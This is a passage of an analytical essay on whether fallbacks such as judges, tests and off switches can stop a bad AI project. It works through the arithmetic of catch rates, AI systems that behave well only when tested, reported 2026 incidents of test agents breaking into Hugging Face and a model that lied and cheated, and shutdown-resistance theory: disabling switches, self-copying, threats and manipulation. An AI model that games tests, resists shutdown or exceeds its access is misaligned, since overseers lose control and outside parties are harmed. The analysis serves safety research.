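In this example, if no alarm is raised, the probability that the project is bad is about 0.012. Bayes' rule gives P(bad | no alarm) = (1 − p)(1 − r) / [(1 − p)(1 − r) + p(1 − f)] = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 0.012, where p is the prior probability that the project is not bad, r is the probability of an alarm if it is bad, and f is the probability of an alarm if it is not.

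So one approved project in 82 is bad, which is the 1.2% used earlier.

Half the alarms are false even though the judge is right nine times in ten about both good and bad targets. Good targets are nine times as common as bad ones, so the judge raises as many false alarms on good targets as correct alarms on bad ones. Builders still have reason to heed an alarm, because launching after one has an expected value of −4,950, with the same gains and losses as before. But builders who know that half of all alarms are false will find it easy to believe that theirs is false.

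Experience won't correct them without serious harm. If they obey a veto, they never launch, so they may never learn whether the target was good. They learn about a missed fault only by suffering its consequences. A judge's record on real projects therefore provides little evidence about f, and provides evidence about r only after a catastrophe.

Approval is also less reassuring if the builders were overconfident. If they should have been only 50% confident in the target, one in ten approved projects is bad. If their confidence was justified but the judge wrongly vetoes 60% of good targets instead of 10%, while still catching 90% of bad ones, the share of approved projects that are bad rises from 1.2% to 2.7%, because the judge approves as many bad projects as before but far fewer good ones. Approval from a judge that vetoes more readily is more reassuring only if that judge also catches more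 bad targets.

### How much testing a catch rate needs

The builders could test the judge before relying on it. In each trial they would present the forecast of a project that they know to be bad and see whether the judge vetoes it. If the judge misses a fraction m of bad projects, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose they want to show that m is below 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a judge who misses 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Then they need

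0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which first holds at n = 299. They need 299 trials without a single miss. If they allow one miss, they need 473.

The number of clean trials needed grows with the stakes. The builders in the main example can tolerate a miss rate of 8%, which 36 clean trials would support. If the possible loss is ten times larger, they need 373 trials, and if it is a hundred times larger, they need more than 3,700. These figures also assume that the trials are independent, and testing forty versions of the same bad target is closer to running one trial than forty.

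A more serious difficulty is that the trials have to resemble the real case. Somebody must already know that a project is bad to use it as a trial, so the testers can use only flaws that people have found. The judge described earlier, who catches every plain flaw and one hidden flaw in five, would pass 299 trials made of plain flaws without a miss. The testers could disguise known flaws, but they can't include a mistake that they are making themselves.

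Yudkowsky wanted builders to trust nothing until they saw that it worked better than they did. In particular, he wanted them to verify that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. This standard is demanding and sensible, but if the AI and its testers disagree about a case, the testers still need some other way to find out which side is right.

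Testing is even harder when the system can react to being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Such deception can also arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers evolved digital organisms and used tests of copying speed to weed out the fast ones. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in the tests and quickly everywhere else.

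Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that thinks there is a 50% chance its coding assistant is trying to write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. If a bad assistant misbehaved in a fixed 1% of cases, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so passing them all would reduce the chance that the assistant is bad to less than 1 in 20,000.

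If the assistant can always tell a test from real use, it behaves well in every test, whatever it intends. Passing all 1,000 tests therefore gives the company no evidence about the assistant's intentions, and the odds stay at 50:50.

If the company instead makes tests and real use indistinguishable, a bad assistant has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour for both. If it gains nothing from behaving well in real use, its best choice is to misbehave in about 1 in 1,000 cases. It then passes the tests about 37% of the time, and after passing it writes about ten pieces of insecure code. Testing helps here, because it catches most bad assistants and restrains the rest. But an assistant that passes still has a probability of about 27% of being bad, far above 1 in 20,000.

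A system that can't recognise a test might still be confident that real use will eventually show some unmistakable sign. It can then behave well until the sign appears, and extra tests won't catch it. A system may also have ways of doing harm that the tester doesn't recognise as harm. A bad system would choose those over behaving well, and no number of tests would expose them. This last case may be the most important for a fallback meant to deal with bad targets, because the builders' inability to recognise the harm is why they need one.

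These models are deliberately simple, and the 50% is an assumption, not an estimate. When they wrote, Kovařík and colleagues knew of no case in which an AI's own deception had defeated a test and led to significant harm, though some systems had correctly recognised that they were being tested. Developers may also find ways to make tests realistic enough. Better AI should help them do so, but it should also help the system being tested to tell a test from real use, and Kovařík and colleagues think it is an open question which effect will be larger. A last judge is especially vulnerable to this problem because the judge sees only a forecast that the AI itself has produced.

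### Noticing before the harm happens

In one drug trial, the earlier tests were misleading and the warning came too late. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody never before given to humans. Monkeys had tolerated doses about 500 times larger. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and all six had received the drug before the first reactions appeared. Each man showed signs of a violent immune reaction within an hour and a half of his dose. All six suffered organ failure but survived.

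The fault was obvious, and doctors were there to see it. Staff could have stopped the trial after each volunteer, but the gap between doses was much shorter than the time the drug took to show its effects, so all six men had received it before anyone had a reason to stop. If the staff had waited a day after the first dose, probably only one man would have fallen ill. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency advised researchers running such trials to observe each of the first volunteers for an adequate period before dosing the next, and staggered dosing became standard for drugs of this kind.

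Staggered dosing limits how much harm can happen before anyone sees the danger, though it doesn't make the danger easier to see. It works when the first sign comes quickly and the first step harms only a few people. An AI project can copy it by extending a system's access a little at a time and waiting after each extension. But each wait has to be longer than the fault takes to appear, which is hard to arrange for a fault like Dave's that takes generations. Staggering also doesn't help if the first step is irreversible, as Yudkowsky thought the launch of a superintelligence would be.

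In general, noticing a fault and stopping the system must together take less time than the harm takes to happen. Recent incidents give some idea of how long noticing takes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

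| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the start of the main attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test have reached the open internet; an OpenAI team notices around this time | −43 |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins | 0 |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | 8 |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | 11 |
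| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 13 |

OpenAI found the answer within a day of its alert. Almost all the delay came before anyone there knew there was something to investigate. Forlini reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

The victim, Hugging Face, noticed what the agents were doing before their builders did, although the builders were best placed to understand them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. A fallback that relies on the builders' own monitoring would have acted about a week after the attack peaked.

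The entry for May shows that a team can see a sign of a fault without recognising the fault. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, and a team that stopped for every odd event would stop very often. Still, 43 days passed between the first sighting and the main attack, so there was time to act.

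Once the agents were inside, there was much less time to notice them. They did much of their work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone. If a company reviews its systems once a week and the review never misses anything, the chance of catching such an attack in progress is 13/168, or about 8%. With a daily review, it is 54%. A fallback can therefore find almost every fault eventually and still have a very low catch rate, since r includes only what it finds in time.

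OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring, so its future delays may be shorter. But its record isn't unusual. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, at least three months earlier. Breaking into another company's systems is also fairly easy to recognise as a fault once somebody looks, because it violates a rule that everyone accepts. A system that faithfully pursued a bad target might not break any rule, so the fault could be harder to recognise.

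These delays can be measured only for incidents that somebody has noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

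## Whether the system lets itself be stopped

If people notice a fault in time and decide to stop the project, their decision works only if the system then stops. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* contrasts two kinds of system. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on its operators. When a system understands its situation and can interfere with its off switch, whether it stops also depends on its own goals.

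### Why a capable system would resist

A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a machine that fetches coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to stay on once it works out that it can't deliver the coffee if somebody turns it off.

Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2021, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates. An agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Each room gives it access to several further states, while shutdown leaves it only one. For most goals, at least one of those further states is better than being off, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown. This result applies to ideal agents with typical goals. Real systems are not ideal and get their goals from training, so the result gives a reason to expect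 resistance but does not predict how often it will happen. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments on this, including one by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which found that unfinished tasks lead some leading language models to resist shutdown.

A capable system has many ways to resist being shut down. Thornley mentions that it could disable the switch, copy itself to other servers, make threats or promises, argue people out of pressing the button, or build a decoy button.

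Let t be the probability that the system tries to defeat its switch, and s the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The system stops with probability 1 − ts. In a weak system s is close to zero, so the switch works whatever the system's goals. As the system becomes more capable, s rises towards 1, and the switch works only if the system doesn't try to defeat it. A perfect record with weak systems is therefore little evidence that the same switch will work on a stronger one.

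The builders in the main example need a catch rate of 0.92. If they notice 97% of faults in time and decide to act on 97% of those, the system must stop in about 97.8% of the cases where they decide to act. When s is close to 1, the chance that the system will try to stay on can be at most about 2.2%.

### A robot that would rather ask

Researchers have therefore looked for goals that give a system no reason to resist. Recall the robot in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which is unsure what is best for the human it serves. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

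0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, and she knows what the action is worth to her, she allows it when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because if the human uses it, she prevents a loss to them both.

This advantage depends on her being right. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which drops below 2 once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. That is a generous margin, but it shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself. If q is the robot's probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10e. Waiting is better than acting only if

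1 − q > e,

so the robot defers only while it is more likely to be wrong about the action than she is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who is never wrong | Waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A robot that is 95% confident does better by ignoring a human who is right nine times in ten. Even if she never makes a mistake, a robot that is 99% confident gains only 0.1 by asking her, and a short delay could outweigh that gain. A robot that keeps learning will tend to move down this table, and there is no reason to expect its supervisor's judgement to improve as fast.

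The model of human error described earlier is more forgiving, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This general solution still involves a trade-off between the robot's confidence and the human's reliability.

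Designers might try to keep the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at its job, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn what she wants in some other way, it might do better to disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

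The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person holding the switch. An AI with Bill's target as its goal would try to cause as much suffering as possible. Bill's reaching for the switch would give it no information about how to cause more, so it would have no reason to let him turn it off. An AI aiming at people's extrapolated wishes might treat a veto as evidence about those wishes, but only until it trusted its own extrapolation more than it trusted the person vetoing it. This kind of deference is therefore least reliable when a target is bad in a way the AI's own calculations can't detect.

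### Small errors

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little human error it can take. Rob is an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% confident that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, because in one case in ten she saves an average of 5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

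40.5 − 41ε,

and Rob should stop asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

A rate of 1.2% is low. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie, bargain, or not know what she wants. Rob always defers below the threshold and never defers above it, so a slight change in Rob's opinion of Alice can take the switch from almost completely reliable to completely unreliable.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, under which free information never makes an ideal chooser worse off, because when Rob defers he not only gets information but also gives up the option of booking after Alice says no. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

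Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable Alice, provided that Rob's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. If the robot may ignore people whose answers it distrusts, designers have to give it the right initial beliefs about those preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs might be very confident in a plan that fixes the climate but permanently turns the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

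Neth also doubts that the robot would always value information. Designers might want a cautious system that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a system can rationally avoid information that might mislead it. Good's theorem also requires the chooser to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible system would allow for mistakes. If it allows for them at all, refusing free information is its best choice in some situation.

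These arguments show that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee deference, but they don't show that r is low. Neth argues that misleading signals are too common for failures to be extremely rare. Proving much about a system's deference requires strong assumptions, which may not hold for the system being built.

### Errors in the robot itself

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot with a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which a robot and a human share a goal that only the human knows. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. In 5% of cases, the action is disastrous and the robot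 has the error. Those cases subtract 2.5 from the expected value, which is more than all the gains add.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot expects to gain by continuing no matter what the human tells it, so it ignores her. It is uncertain about her preferences, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it is certain about the part of its goal that is wrong.

If the designers instead force the robot to obey a stop order, she can ask for the safe action and order a stop if the robot does anything else, which makes the game worth 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can give it the order, the faulty version will take it. The designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but then it would shut down even when it was working properly. They could make it indifferent by compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down, but then the slightest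 gain from avoiding the button would lead it to avoid the button. Carey suggests that it might gain by finding another use for the button's parts.

A shutdown button is for cases where everything else has gone wrong, so Carey wants it to depend on as little else as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough to verify, that could stop the system even if the rest of its code were badly mistaken. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or ignore it. Carey thinks it feasible to describe such a system but doesn't provide one.

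His objection matters for the arithmetic because only bad outcomes count towards r. A switch that works on every correctly built robot but fails on every faulty one would pass most tests and still do nothing about implementation failures.

### What Thornley proves

Thornley asks whether an agent could leave its shutdown button alone without sharing human goals. The shutdown problem, which Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, never tries to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is hard.

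The first theorem links what an agent prefers to what it does. If it would rather nobody pressed the button, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it would rather somebody did, it will try to bring that about. The assumptions sound innocent:

- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a better chance of that outcome.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
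- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button for its own sake.

The theorem also assumes that tampering costs the agent nothing, a condition Thornley later drops.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one. The theorem assumes completeness, which means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five of them before either an early or a late shutdown. For a given shutdown time, it prefers more facts. Each of the six early outcomes can then tie with at most one of the six late outcomes, because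 the late outcomes all have different ranks. So at most six of the 36 pairs are ties, and in the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference that it could satisfy by changing when it shuts down.

Tampering usually takes time and effort, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, as any reasonably useful agent should. If it expects somebody to press the button tonight, it would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent that, since it could then discover the 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent is more useful, but it is also willing to give up more to keep running.

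These theorems show that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button only if it violates at least one of their assumptions. They don't show that every useful agent will resist shutdown. As Thornley notes, we can't be more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than that it violates one of the assumptions. Our confidence in such a violation is therefore an upper limit on r for any system able to defeat its switch.

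The obvious assumption to drop is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the shutdown button. Developers could penalise it in training whenever it blocked the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of. Its aversion might also be strong enough to deter it in training but too weak when it later found an unusually good opportunity.

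Thornley prefers to give up completeness. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may still be unable to choose after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If the careers had been exactly tied, the £100 would have settled it. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between outcomes that differ in when shutdown happens. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that the agent prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four by any given shutdown time, but no number of extra facts would make it prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it would have no reason to give up anything to delay shutdown.

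Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, small simulated grids that an agent moves around. The agents collected coins and could press buttons that made the game last longer. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available, and showed almost no preference between longer and shorter games. This shows that training can produce the behaviour in a simple setting, but not that the behaviour would survive in a system that could deceive its trainers or copy itself.

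*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this approach doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its goal. It could therefore work even if the goal is bad. A version of Bill's AI built this way would cause as much suffering as it could in the time it had, but it wouldn't try to get more time. The switch would work when someone pressed it, but it couldn't undo the suffering already caused.

### Systems that aim at shutdown

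In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI a single final goal, to shut down. On its own, this goal makes the AI safe but useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version by Martin and colleagues in which the off state gives the agent zero reward and every other state gives a negative reward, so the agent goes straight to the off state and does no work.

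Goldstein and Robinson make the AI useful by putting obstacles between it and its shutdown button. They might lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and promise to open it once the AI finishes a task. An AI that can't hack would do the task, while one that has learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill on anyone else.

Shutdown is a much easier goal to define than human flourishing. It also avoids a problem with other goals that seem modest. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting and making more forever. Once an AI has shut down, it can't keep checking. An AI with the goal of shutting down might still try to disempower people first so they couldn't interfere, but Goldstein and Robinson think that simply trying to shut down would usually be more likely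 to succeed.

Soares and colleagues objected that an AI that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would then be off, and its makers could start again. This is incomplete, because the AI could get people to press the button by starting to do something terrible. The reply works only if the AI has a less harmful way to get shut down that is also easier.

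*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second, to pursue if it can't shut down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI capable enough to worry about can get out and reach a simple, fast off button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the builders can make it.

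If the builders fear that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the internet, for example, they can set up a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can include puzzles about what other people are thinking that shut the AI down when solved. These should be easier than manipulating an actual person. An AI that gained either ability would use it to trigger the shutdown, because it wants to be shut down, whereas builders' tripwires are often ones that a dangerous AI would try to avoid. Nobody has to notice the fault or decide how to respond, so this mechanism avoids two of the steps at which other fallbacks fail.

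Conitzer sketches a theorem under which builders with such a valve would never create a dangerous AI. It describes each AI by a list of its abilities and their levels, and makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a lower set that is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. The builders will test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
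3. That AI will leave the inner sandbox and press the button immediately.
4. The builders will then stop making stronger AIs.

The proof takes one step. Before creating a dangerous AI, the builders would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. The difficulty is all in the four assumptions. The builders must foresee every dangerous ability, progress must come without large jumps, training must really instil the goal, and people must not continue after a warning. If each assumption had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold only 66% of the time. The valve might still work if one of them failed, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. For the theorem alone to give the builders their 0.92, each of those chances would have to be about 98%.

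The third assumption can fail in many ways. The AI might destroy far more than itself to be sure of shutting down, or first launch other AIs to check that it had succeeded. A system trained to complete every objective might finish its second goal before its first, perhaps by making major changes to the world. People could also come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then reaches the button.

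Conitzer hoped to show at least that adding the valve to other precautions could never make things worse. He can't prove this, because the valve might have a false alarm and stop an AI that would have escaped control but turned out to be wonderful. To rule this out, he would have to assume that people want every worryingly capable AI shut down, including those that would have done good.

In the most ambitious projects, the valve would always fire, because an AI needs the abilities that trigger it to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes or reduce suffering everywhere. A working valve would shut down any AI capable of achieving the goal, so f is 1 and the builders give up the whole expected gain. Starting with the valve in place would then be worth less than not starting. The builders could recover the gain only by removing the valve before launch, which would also remove the protection.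 The valve suits builders who want a limited system and are afraid of accidentally making a stronger one.

Conitzer warns that his approach shouldn't give anyone "false confidence that we can safely charge ahead with advancing AI." He sees it as one tool among several.

### A switch that needs guards

If none of these designs works, builders could still try to protect the switch by isolating the computers, restricting the system's permissions and posting guards at the power supply. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that because cooperative agents are hard to build, regulators should require protections outside the agent, including limits on what it can do before anyone needs to stop it.

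Under the *Non-Adversarial Principle*, a design rule associated with Yudkowsky, builders faced with an off switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to stop the AI from destroying it. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but nobody runs the station expecting the core to melt and the shell to hold. Similarly, builders should still cut an unproven AI off from the internet, but they should be astonished if it tries to get out.

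The rule exists because a system looking for ways around its safeguards may consider ways its builders never imagined. The builders can block every escape they think of and still have little idea how many remain. Conitzer's valve satisfies one half of the rule but comes close to breaking the other, because the AI seeks its off switch but also spends its time looking for a way out of a box.

A switch that builders must defend can still strengthen the case for starting. Suppose they expect the system to attack the switch and give their defences a 95% chance of holding. If noticing and deciding each have a 97% chance of success, r is about 0.89, which is much better than having no switch but below the 0.92 they need. The 95% is also the least reliable of the three numbers, because it is a guess that a capable search for weaknesses will find none they have missed. And if they expect an attack,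 they know the system's goal conflicts with theirs in at least one respect. That alone doesn't make the goal bad, since the coffee-fetcher would resist too, but it should make them less sure that they have built what they intended. While they can still call the project off, they would do better to reconsider it than to strengthen the switch's defences.

A system that cooperated fully with shutdown would remove this problem. The results above all concern how to build such a system or why that is hard, and they assume it is already running. Even a perfectly cooperative system stops only if someone tells it to. With perfect cooperation, r in the example would rise to 0.97², or about 0.94. That is enough to justify starting when the possible loss is 10,000, but not when it is 100,000, because the builders would then need an r of 0.992.

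## Whether people stop the project, and what stopping restores

If the builders in the main example notice 97% of faults in time and their system obeys perfectly, they must decide to stop in about 95% of those cases to reach the 0.92 they need. They will make that decision long after they planned for it, when they may have revenue, customers and rivals they didn't have at the start.

### A promise that is hard to keep

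Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who applied the idea to government policy in 1977, gave the example of a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. The government can announce that it will never build dams to protect the area. But once people have built houses there anyway, its best choice is to protect them, so people who foresee this won't believe the announcement.

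A promise to stop an AI project can fail in the same way. Take the builders with the 95% fallback, whose project is worth +30 to the world if they obey every alarm. Suppose that a regulator lets them start only because they promise to obey. They would receive 20 of the 100 that a good outcome is worth, and bear 1% of the loss of 10,000 from a bad one. If an alarm sounds, stopping will cost them 60 in revenue, jobs and reputation. At the start, keeping the promise has an expected value to them of

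0.81 × 20 − 0.005 × 100 − 0.185 × 60 = 4.6.

The first term covers the good outcomes they allow, the second covers the bad outcomes they miss, and the third covers all alarms, true and false. Since 4.6 is greater than zero, they make the promise and intend to keep it.

After an alarm sounds, the target is about 51% likely to be bad. Continuing is then worth about −42 to the builders and stopping is worth −60, so they continue. Continuing is worth about −5,100 to the world as a whole, but 99% of the possible loss falls on people other than the builders. A regulator who foresaw this would treat the project as if it had no fallback and value it at −911 instead of +30.

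If the alarm had sounded when stopping cost only 10, the builders would have stopped. The cost of stopping tends to rise as a project succeeds, so the builders may become less willing to stop just as the system becomes more dangerous. Builders who would die in a catastrophe are risking their lives as well as money, but each builder's life is only one of the billions at risk.

Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision whether to stop, because it is gone either way. It often does, since stopping means admitting that the money bought nothing. One argument for continuing resembles this mistake but is sound. If a project costs 50 in total and its builders have spent 45, finishing it costs only 5, so it can be worth finishing even if it wasn't worth starting.

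### Why nobody wants to press the button

Steve Newman's *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives several more reasons why people might be reluctant to stop. The person who would have to shut the AI down often works for the organisation that built it. Employees, shareholders and customers know exactly what they would lose in a shutdown, while everyone else gains only a smaller chance of some unknown disaster. A successful shutdown also prevents the disaster that would have shown it was necessary. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, no explosion would have shown that launching in cold weather was dangerous.

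Newman also thinks people put off the decision in small, reasonable steps. NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad in 2022 while a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time the forecast left no doubt, it was too late to move the rocket.

The presidential commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident complicates his claim that NASA's leaders declined to delay the launch despite explicit warnings about the cold. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The officials who made the final decision had the authority to stop the launch, but they didn't know about the original advice or the continuing objections.

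In a normal review, those who wanted to launch had to prove it was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had to prove it was unsafe. When the evidence is weak on both sides, that change alone can determine whether anyone stops the project.

Newman's main example is the board of OpenAI, which dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon took him back under pressure. Senior employees were about to receive large payouts from a share sale that would have collapsed without him. A reader of the essay objected that the board had support until people realised it had no good reason to offer, and concluded that a switch works for anyone who has a real reason to use it. That may be right about the board, but if a target has a subtle flaw, the person who controls the switch may have a real reason that nobody else finds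 convincing.

### The judge that keeps vetoing

A stop can fail even when nobody is selfish. In Cederborg's example, a sensible team fears a rival's launch, so it disables a judge that keeps vetoing. Whether disabling the judge is reasonable depends on what the repeated vetoes mean.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judge is broken and vetoes everything. If it works, it catches 90% of bad targets and wrongly vetoes 10% of good ones. The team submits three designs, each with a 90% chance of being good, and the judge vetoes all three. A working judge would veto any one of them with probability 0.18. If the designs are independent, the probability that the judge is broken is now

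0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.18³) ≈ 0.95.

The third design then has only about a 12% chance of being bad, and launching it without the judge is worth about −1,100. If there is a 20% chance that the rival will cause a loss of 10,000 unless the team launches first, waiting is worth −2,000, so disabling the judge looks less bad than waiting.

Suppose that the three designs rest on the same assumption, so that they are all good or all bad, and the judge gives the same answer each time. The team then learns no more from three vetoes than from one. The chance that the judge is broken is only 38%, the chance that the target is bad is 35%, and launching is worth about −3,400, so the team should wait. But people who haven't noticed the shared assumption will do the first calculation and see nothing wrong with it.

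Cederborg thinks more research on alignment targets could help. If it showed that every available target was bad, the team would at least know to look for another way to stop the rival, even one with serious drawbacks and a lower chance of success. He also warns that the people in charge may not be sensible. They may not be the people who worked out how to hit an alignment target, and if they are certain that their target is objectively right, they may remove the judge.

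After a successful stop, people still have to decide what to do next. Conitzer considers a safety valve that shuts down an AI that becomes too capable, and asks whether people might switch the AI back on and make it slightly harder for it to shut itself down. He thinks restarting could make sense if they first studied what happened and learned enough to be comfortable with it, but restarting at once would make the original valve pointless. Developers might also compete by taking larger and larger risks, strengthening the inner sandbox each time until the AI did its job instead of stopping. If each round had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in five rounds would be about 41%.

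### The stops of 2026

Several organisations did stop in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Astra is OpenAI's line of flagship models.

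| Date (2026) | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of some OpenAI training on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| August | AISI's riskiest cyber tests | AISI was ready to resume most testing by 1 October |
| From 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
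| Reported in late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra |

These cases show that companies will sometimes stop their own work. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and nobody outside the company had ordered the August pause.

The pauses were also short and partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that even as OpenAI paused parts of the work, it said it would eventually release Astra. The pressure from rivals also continued during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub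 Pachocki, who described at the briefing on the pause an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the technology and to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI.

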